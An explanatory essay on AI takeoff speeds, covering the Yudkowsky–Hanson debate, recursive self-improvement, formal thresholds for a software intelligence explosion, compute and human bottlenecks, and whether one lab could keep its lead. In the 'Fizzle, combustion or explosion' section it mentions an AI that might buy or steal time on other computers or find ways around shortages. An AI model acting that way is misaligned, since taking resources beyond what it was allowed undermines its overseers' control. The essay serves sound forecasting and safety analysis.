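Someone who accepts everything except the last claim should expect very fast progress shared among many firms and countries. Long arguments like this are also weaker than they look. A reader who gave each claim an 80% chance, assuming the ones before it were true, would give all five together only about a 33% chance. But even if the argument is wrong, AI progress could still jump for other reasons, such as a sudden increase in spending.

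History supports the claim that cascades and cycles can cause sudden jumps. Fermi's pile was a cycle that crossed a threshold, and the copper-based superconductors look like a cascade. Most of the ten largest jumps in AI Impacts' study seem to have come instead from ambition, unusual demand or a distance that someone finally managed to cross. However, the argument requires only some clear cases and a reason to expect the same mechanisms in AI.

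### Jumps in a heavily studied field

AI research has already had at least one broad insight, the transformer, and AI now helps write the code for new AI. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind nevertheless expect large jumps to be rare. Their argument applies to any field where thousands of people and billions of dollars go into improving one thing.

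Work in such a field splits into many smaller problems. Some solutions are complements. If an AI assistant needs good memory, planning and vision, its planning and vision will still limit it after a jump in memory alone. Other solutions are substitutes, so overall progress is the sum of many contributions, which rarely all jump at once. People also tend to find the easy improvements first, which leaves fewer big ones for later.

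Shah and colleagues apply this explicitly to Yudkowsky's list. They expect all five of his factors to matter, and agree that cycles and recursion could make progress drastically faster. But they expect general ability to rise smoothly with compute, data and research effort, including effort by AI. Suppose each tenfold increase in research effort adds 10 points to a test score. If AI researchers multiply the effort a thousandfold in one month, the score rises by 30 points that month. The score jumps when plotted against time, even though it rises by the same amount with each tenfold increase in effort. DeepMind's position is therefore closer to Yudkowsky's than it sounds, since people who need time to prepare care about how fast ability rises over time.

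The evidence for smooth progress comes mostly from broad tests. Shah and colleagues cite one study that predicted overall scores to within 20 percentage points across a tenfold increase in compute. Another predicted the average error on 17 tasks to within one point, using a twentieth of the compute. Performance on single tasks is less predictable, but very few models have gone from guessing to more than 90% correct in one step.

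Some jumps on single tasks come from how the tasks are scored. If a problem has ten steps and a model gets each one right 80% of the time, it solves 11% of the problems. At 95% per step, it solves 60%, so a moderate improvement at each step raises the score more than fivefold. Shah and colleagues concede that users often care about the whole answer, so such a jump may still matter.

Complements can also make a jump larger. Suppose a system is only as good as the weakest of its five parts, and four score 100 while the fifth scores 10. Improving any of the four doesn't help, but raising the fifth to 100 makes the system ten times as good. DeepMind's argument is strongest when researchers can tell which part is weakest and can improve it gradually. That is probably normal in a field where so many people test the products. Shah and colleagues accept that the argument might not hold after a radical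 change in how people build AI.

### Recursion and "magic"

Recursion differs from an ordinary cycle because each improvement also makes the process better at finding the next one. In Fermi's pile, neutrons split atoms, which release more neutrons, but each neutron is no more effective at splitting atoms than the last. Interest in a savings account likewise earns more interest, but at the same rate. Recursion would be like using the interest to raise the rate.

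One reader of the 2008 debate asked for a mathematical definition. A simple version starts from

dA/dt = m × A

where A is ability and m is its growth rate. In a plain cycle m is constant, so A grows exponentially. Under recursion m depends on A. If m rises with A, growth accelerates, and if m falls, growth slows down, as EURISKO's did.

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) argues that human inventions have never fed back into the design of the human brain. Farming, science and computers all led to further inventions, but nobody could use them to enlarge the brain, speed up its neurons or rewrite its basic methods.

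Hanson replied in 2008 that many innovations had widened the range of things people could deliberately change. Selective breeding, for example, let farmers choose the size of their cows. Each such innovation made it easier to improve everything else, yet lasting changes in the growth rate were very rare. He asked why only changes to the design of minds should count as recursive.

Yudkowsky answered that some changes lie closer to the root of the process. Better cows don't change how people think, while a better brain could improve farming, science and everything else people do. Hanson still seems right that recursion is a matter of degree. Engineers have long used computer chips to design better chips, but people did much of the work. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, suggest that AI may differ in the share of the work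 it does to produce its successor. If so, the disagreement is mostly about how strong the feedback is, which researchers can try to measure.

Yudkowsky used "magic" to mean feats that only a smarter mind could foresee. He thought Victorians asked about the future would have predicted flying machines and gigantic engines but not nanotechnology, even though it was humans who later thought of it. A gun would be even stranger to a wolf than nanotechnology would be to a Victorian. He therefore expected that an AI looking for ways to improve itself would find bigger jumps than he could imagine.

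This is a good reason to be uncertain, but not to expect a jump. As another reader pointed out, people are also bad at predicting which seemingly impossible feats will prove possible. An AI might meet unforeseen obstacles. And no observation could count against "magic" in the way that finding that a cycle's k is below 1 counts against runaway growth.

### Fizzle, combustion or explosion

In 2013 Yudkowsky tried to make the dispute more precise by asking about "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much thinking ability an AI gains by using the ability it already has to find better algorithms or get more computing power. He described three possibilities, using the k of a nuclear pile as a metaphor.

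If k is below 1, the process fizzles out. Many problems need exponentially more computing power for steady gains. In an extreme case, an AI that invests 1,000 units of thought might get back only the base-ten logarithm of that number, 3. Reinvesting those 3 units would raise the return to just 3.001. In that case, millions of copies of a brilliant scientist would achieve only slightly more than a single copy.

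If k is slightly above 1, the result is what Yudkowsky called combustion. The world economy is already full of clever people who reinvest what they gain, and it has grown roughly exponentially. AI would take over more and more of the work, and growth would gradually shift to a faster rate. Yudkowsky attributed this view to Hanson, but noted that Hanson had not confirmed it.

An explosion requires k to be well above 1 without counting slow steps such as building chip factories. Yudkowsky compared this to a pile that can sustain its reaction on prompt neutrons alone. An AI might rewrite its own software, or buy or steal time on other computers, and use the gains immediately. His main evidence was that evolution didn't take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so better brains didn't seem to become exponentially harder to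 find. He called this argument "incredibly oversimplified". It may also be a poor guide to AI, since programmers' difficulties could be quite different from those of natural selection.

Yudkowsky presented all this as an open problem. He wanted people on each side to write their expected returns as formulas, so that the historical record could rule some of them out. He also pointed out that an AI that runs short of something may look for a way around the shortage, whereas the uranium in a nuclear pile does nothing when somebody inserts a cadmium rod.

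### The threshold for software research

Economists and AI researchers have since written such formulas. Most of the formulas describe a scenario in which AI does all AI research while the supply of chips stays fixed, so only the software can improve.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) begins with one AI researcher that writes one paper a month. After enough papers, the software becomes twice as efficient, so the same chips can run twice as many researchers. The table extends Forethought's two examples to a fourth doubling.

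| Doubling | AI researchers | Fizzle: papers needed | Fizzle: months | Explosion: papers needed | Explosion: months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Second | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Third | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |
| Fourth | 8 | 54 | 6.8 | 6.8 | 0.8 |

Research becomes harder in both examples. In the fizzle, each doubling needs three times as many papers as the last, but there are only twice as many researchers to write them. In the explosion, each doubling needs only 1.5 times as many papers as the last. If that pattern never changed, the software would become infinitely efficient after eight months. The threshold is where each doubling needs exactly twice as many papers as the last, because every doubling then takes two months.

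A more general version, which Chan and colleagues use, is

dA/dt = A^(1 − β) × E^λ

Here A is the quality of the software and E is research effort. β describes how quickly new ideas become harder to find, and λ describes how much extra researchers help. This is the growth equation from the discussion of cycles, with 1 − β in place of φ and an allowance for researchers who duplicate one another's work. If AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips, E rises in proportion to A. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λ − β), so growth accelerates if λ is larger than β. Researchers usually write this condition as

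r = λ ÷ β > 1

where r stands for the returns to research effort.

Estimates of r compare how fast software improved with how fast the number of human researchers grew. Forethought reports central estimates from the research group Epoch AI: 0.8 for computer chess, 1.4 for image recognition and 3.5 for a class of logic problems. Chan and colleagues use newer figures from Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025). The central estimates for three areas of AI research run from 1.2 to 1.9, but two of the three plausible ranges extend below 1, one of them to 0.38.

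Averaging the three areas gives a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. Chan and colleagues start with software efficiency doubling every 4.5 months, a recent estimate for training. Each doubling then takes about 76% (2^(−0.39)) as long as the one before. After nine doublings, which take about 17 months, progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start, so a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

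The equation must fail at some point, because by the same sum all the remaining doublings, infinitely many of them, would fit into less than two more months. Some problems have to be solved one after another, and chips can run only so fast. The average λ is also suspiciously high. A value above 1 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress, even though they sometimes repeat one another's work. If λ were 1 and r stayed the same, the tenfold speed-up would take about 23 months.

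Progress could be fast even below the threshold, because automation would add so many researchers at the start. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips can generate about 10 trillion tokens (pieces of words) a day. In one set of tests, AI models used about 500,000 tokens on tasks lasting up to eight hours. At that rate, the chips could do 20 million working days of research every day. Chan and colleagues allow for an error of a factor of ten in either direction, and assume that AI as good as the best human researchers would cost no more to run than today's models.

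Forethought imagines that software is doubling every month when AI takes over the research. If r is 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, but the software still becomes about 30 times better within a year. Someone living through that year might find it hard to tell whether progress was slowing down or speeding up.

### Chips, training time and human work

All the estimates of r come from years in which researchers' compute was growing rapidly. Some of the improvement credited to ideas may have come from the added compute, as the transformer's growing advantage at larger scales suggests. For this and related reasons, Forethought lowered its best guess for r from 1–4 to 0.5–2 for the case where the supply of chips stays fixed.

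The effect depends on how easily thought can replace experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. Two inputs are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. Suppose σ is 0.5 and the two inputs have equal weight, so that

research effort = 2 ÷ (1/K + 1/L)

where K is compute for experiments and L is the amount of thinking. With both at 1, research effort is 1. Raising L to 100 raises effort only to 1.98, and no amount of thinking can raise it above 2. Runaway growth would then require φ to be above 1, which means that even a fixed number of human researchers would have caused an explosion by themselves.

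*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates σ from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. As compute became cheaper relative to wages, the companies used much more of it per employee. This gave a σ of 2.58, which suggested that compute and thought are good substitutes. But researchers may need to test ideas on models nearly as large as the best ones, and such tests became more expensive as models grew. When Whitfill and Wu allowed for this, the estimate fell to −0.10. σ can't be negative, but this estimate was statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, more thinking would be useless without more experiments.

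The data are too weak to show which of these answers is right. They consist of 27 yearly observations, and Whitfill and Wu assume that each company always used a third as much compute for research as for training. They warn that the result near zero could be badly wrong if this ratio changed. The ratio is also uncertain, since Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments.

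Even a middle value of σ could prevent an explosion. If σ is 1 and compute accounts for two thirds of research effort, as Ho and Whitfill suppose in one calculation, the returns to thinking alone fall by about two thirds. As a rough illustration, this would reduce Chan and colleagues' average λ from 1.40 to 0.47. Each doubling would then take about 46% longer than the last, instead of 24% less time.

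Forethought replies that AI researchers could make better use of each experiment by removing errors beforehand, stopping failing tests early and learning more from small models. OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models that used less than a thousandth of its compute. In Whitfill and Wu's model, however, such predictions would change the threshold only if AI kept getting better at them.

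The largest training runs can last three months or more. Forethought suggests dividing efficiency gains between better models and shorter runs. With a 30-fold gain, for example, a company could train a model in a third of the time and use the remaining tenfold gain to make it more capable.

Human work is another possible bottleneck. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes gains in efficiency, which let the same chips do more AI research, from gains in capability, which reduce the share of tasks that only people can do. Even if AI did its share instantly, people would still limit the speed of research as long as every task remained essential. Research would go twice as fast if people still had to do half the work, ten times as fast if they had to do a tenth, and 100 times as fast if they had to do a hundredth. A more capable AI could raise these limits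 by taking over more of the tasks, but running more copies of the same AI could not.

These calculations may be too pessimistic in one respect, because the supply of chips will probably not stay fixed. AI companies can spend their revenue on more chips, so part of the feedback runs through the wider economy. That loop is slower, since new factories take years to build.

### How close is the threshold?

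Cunningham and colleagues tried to measure the present strength of the feedback using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test scores. Making algorithms 2.7 times as efficient raises a model's score by about 6.5 points. Research inputs and algorithmic efficiency have both roughly tripled each year, so Cunningham and colleagues assume that a given percentage increase in research effort eventually improves algorithms by about the same percentage. For the feedback to sustain itself, the extra 6.5 points must therefore make research at least 2.7 times as productive, or about 15% more productive per point.

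The actual figure seems to have been about 9% per point. The index rose by 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) and Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's engineers reported that AI had made them about four times as productive, but the threshold required roughly a tenfold gain. The fourfold figure is itself probably too high, because it is based on the engineers' impressions of their own work. However, the 9% is an average, and the latest points may have raised productivity more than the first ones. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback was not yet self-sustaining but was getting stronger.

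AI progress could also pass the threshold only briefly. If a program uses a chip at 50% of its top speed, perfecting the program can at most double its speed. AI may make such improvements very quickly, but further progress would then depend on problems where AI is less useful.

AI is quickly taking over research work at AI companies, according to the companies' own figures. Chan and colleagues report that by August 2026, AI was doing 26% of Anthropic's research and development work with at most broad direction from people, up from 1% in March. Cunningham and colleagues note that OpenAI announced in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used by AI coding work inside the company had grown 100-fold in six months. However, Chan and colleagues add that OpenAI's GPT-6 could not solve some debugging problems from the company's own research that experienced people can solve in hours or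 days.

The evidence on how well AI can invent is mixed, and none of these figures measures that ability. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Si, Yang and Hashimoto in which AI's ideas for AI research earned high ratings compared with people's ideas. They also cite Trehan and Chopra, who in 2026 described four attempts to have AI do research on its own and found weaknesses in how it judged ideas and carried them out. When Anthropic compared its models with human researchers at making research decisions, its models from 2025 did better half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time in April 2026.

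Routine work and invention are probably complements. If AI does the routine work at almost no cost but people still have to supply the insights, research will speed up until the supply of insights limits it. Trehan and Chopra's results suggest that AI had not removed this limit by the start of 2026, but four attempts are a small sample and models have improved since.

### Mathematics and the pace ahead

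AI's progress in mathematics makes it harder to believe that insight will remain a human speciality. Moll and Imas cite the example of OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem.

Mathematics, however, is unusually well suited to AI. A computer can check a formal proof, so a model can practise with fast and reliable feedback, and testing each idea doesn't require training a huge model. But proving one theorem doesn't usually make the AI better at proving the next. Cunningham and colleagues think that AI could accelerate in such easily checked work before it accelerates more broadly.

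Some forecasters expect AI to automate AI research soon. Chan and colleagues note that the length of the tasks AI can complete, measured by how long they take humans, has doubled about every three months since 2024. If that continued, AI could complete research projects lasting several months by mid-2028, though they call such extrapolations tentative. In May 2026 Jack Clark of Anthropic gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system would be able to build its own successor without human help.

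Earlier forecasts were lower. Cunningham and colleagues cite an August 2025 survey by the evaluation group METR about the growth of effective compute (computing power multiplied by software efficiency). Experts gave a median chance of 20% that this growth would become three times as fast by 2029, and superforecasters, people with unusually good prediction records, gave 8%. These forecasts concern a different event from Clark's and came before most of the growth in AI's share of research at Anthropic, so the gap may not reflect a disagreement about the same evidence.

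### Christiano's case for a gradual takeoff

Feedback can become very strong without starting suddenly. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), Paul Christiano predicted that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. Doubling in four years means growing about 19% a year, so even this "slow" takeoff would be far faster than the world economy has ever grown.

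Christiano's main argument is that before anyone builds an AI that is superb at research, somebody will build one that is quite good at it. The weaker one will already be useful, so progress will speed up before it becomes explosive. He also doubts that the difference between humans and chimpanzees is a good precedent. Chimpanzees were not selected for their ability to develop technology, so nothing pushed them steadily in that direction, whereas AI companies want useful machines at every stage.

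World output is a weak measure here because regulation and slow adoption can keep a capable AI from doing much for the economy. Output might still be growing at an ordinary rate when AI research takes off. Moll and Imas, for example, forecast modest growth during an explosion in AI capabilities. Christiano's argument about AI itself has held up better so far, since AI took over research work at Anthropic and OpenAI over many months and several models. But a rise from 1% to 26% in five months is gradual only in the sense that people had a chance to notice it.

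### Would one project keep the gains?

Yudkowsky's example of the human brain suggests that one project could get far ahead of all the others, since humans gained a series of improvements that chimpanzees did not. Hanson objected that a chimpanzee cannot borrow a useful human gene, but firms can copy innovations by hiring one another's employees, taking apart one another's products and reading one another's papers. French spinners copied British machines in this way, and Hanson expected AI companies to do much the same.

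Improvements that an AI makes to itself might leak less, because a company need not publish or sell them. But a model is a file, which a thief can copy much more easily than a cotton mill.

The speed of progress may matter more than secrecy. Chan and colleagues cite a May 2026 estimate that open models, which anyone can download, trail the best closed ones by about four months. If software doubles in efficiency every 4.5 months, a four-month lead makes the leader's software 1.9 times as efficient as a rival's. If progress becomes ten times as fast, the same lead makes the leader's software more than 400 times as efficient. So even if Hanson is right that every innovation leaks within a few months, one project could still gain an enormous advantage.

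This calculation assumes that the lead stays the same length in months. The lead might shrink if rivals also use AI to speed up their copying, or if the leader starts to run out of improvements. Rivals with more chips could also make up for worse software. But the lead could grow if the leader's better AI helps it earn more money and buy more chips.
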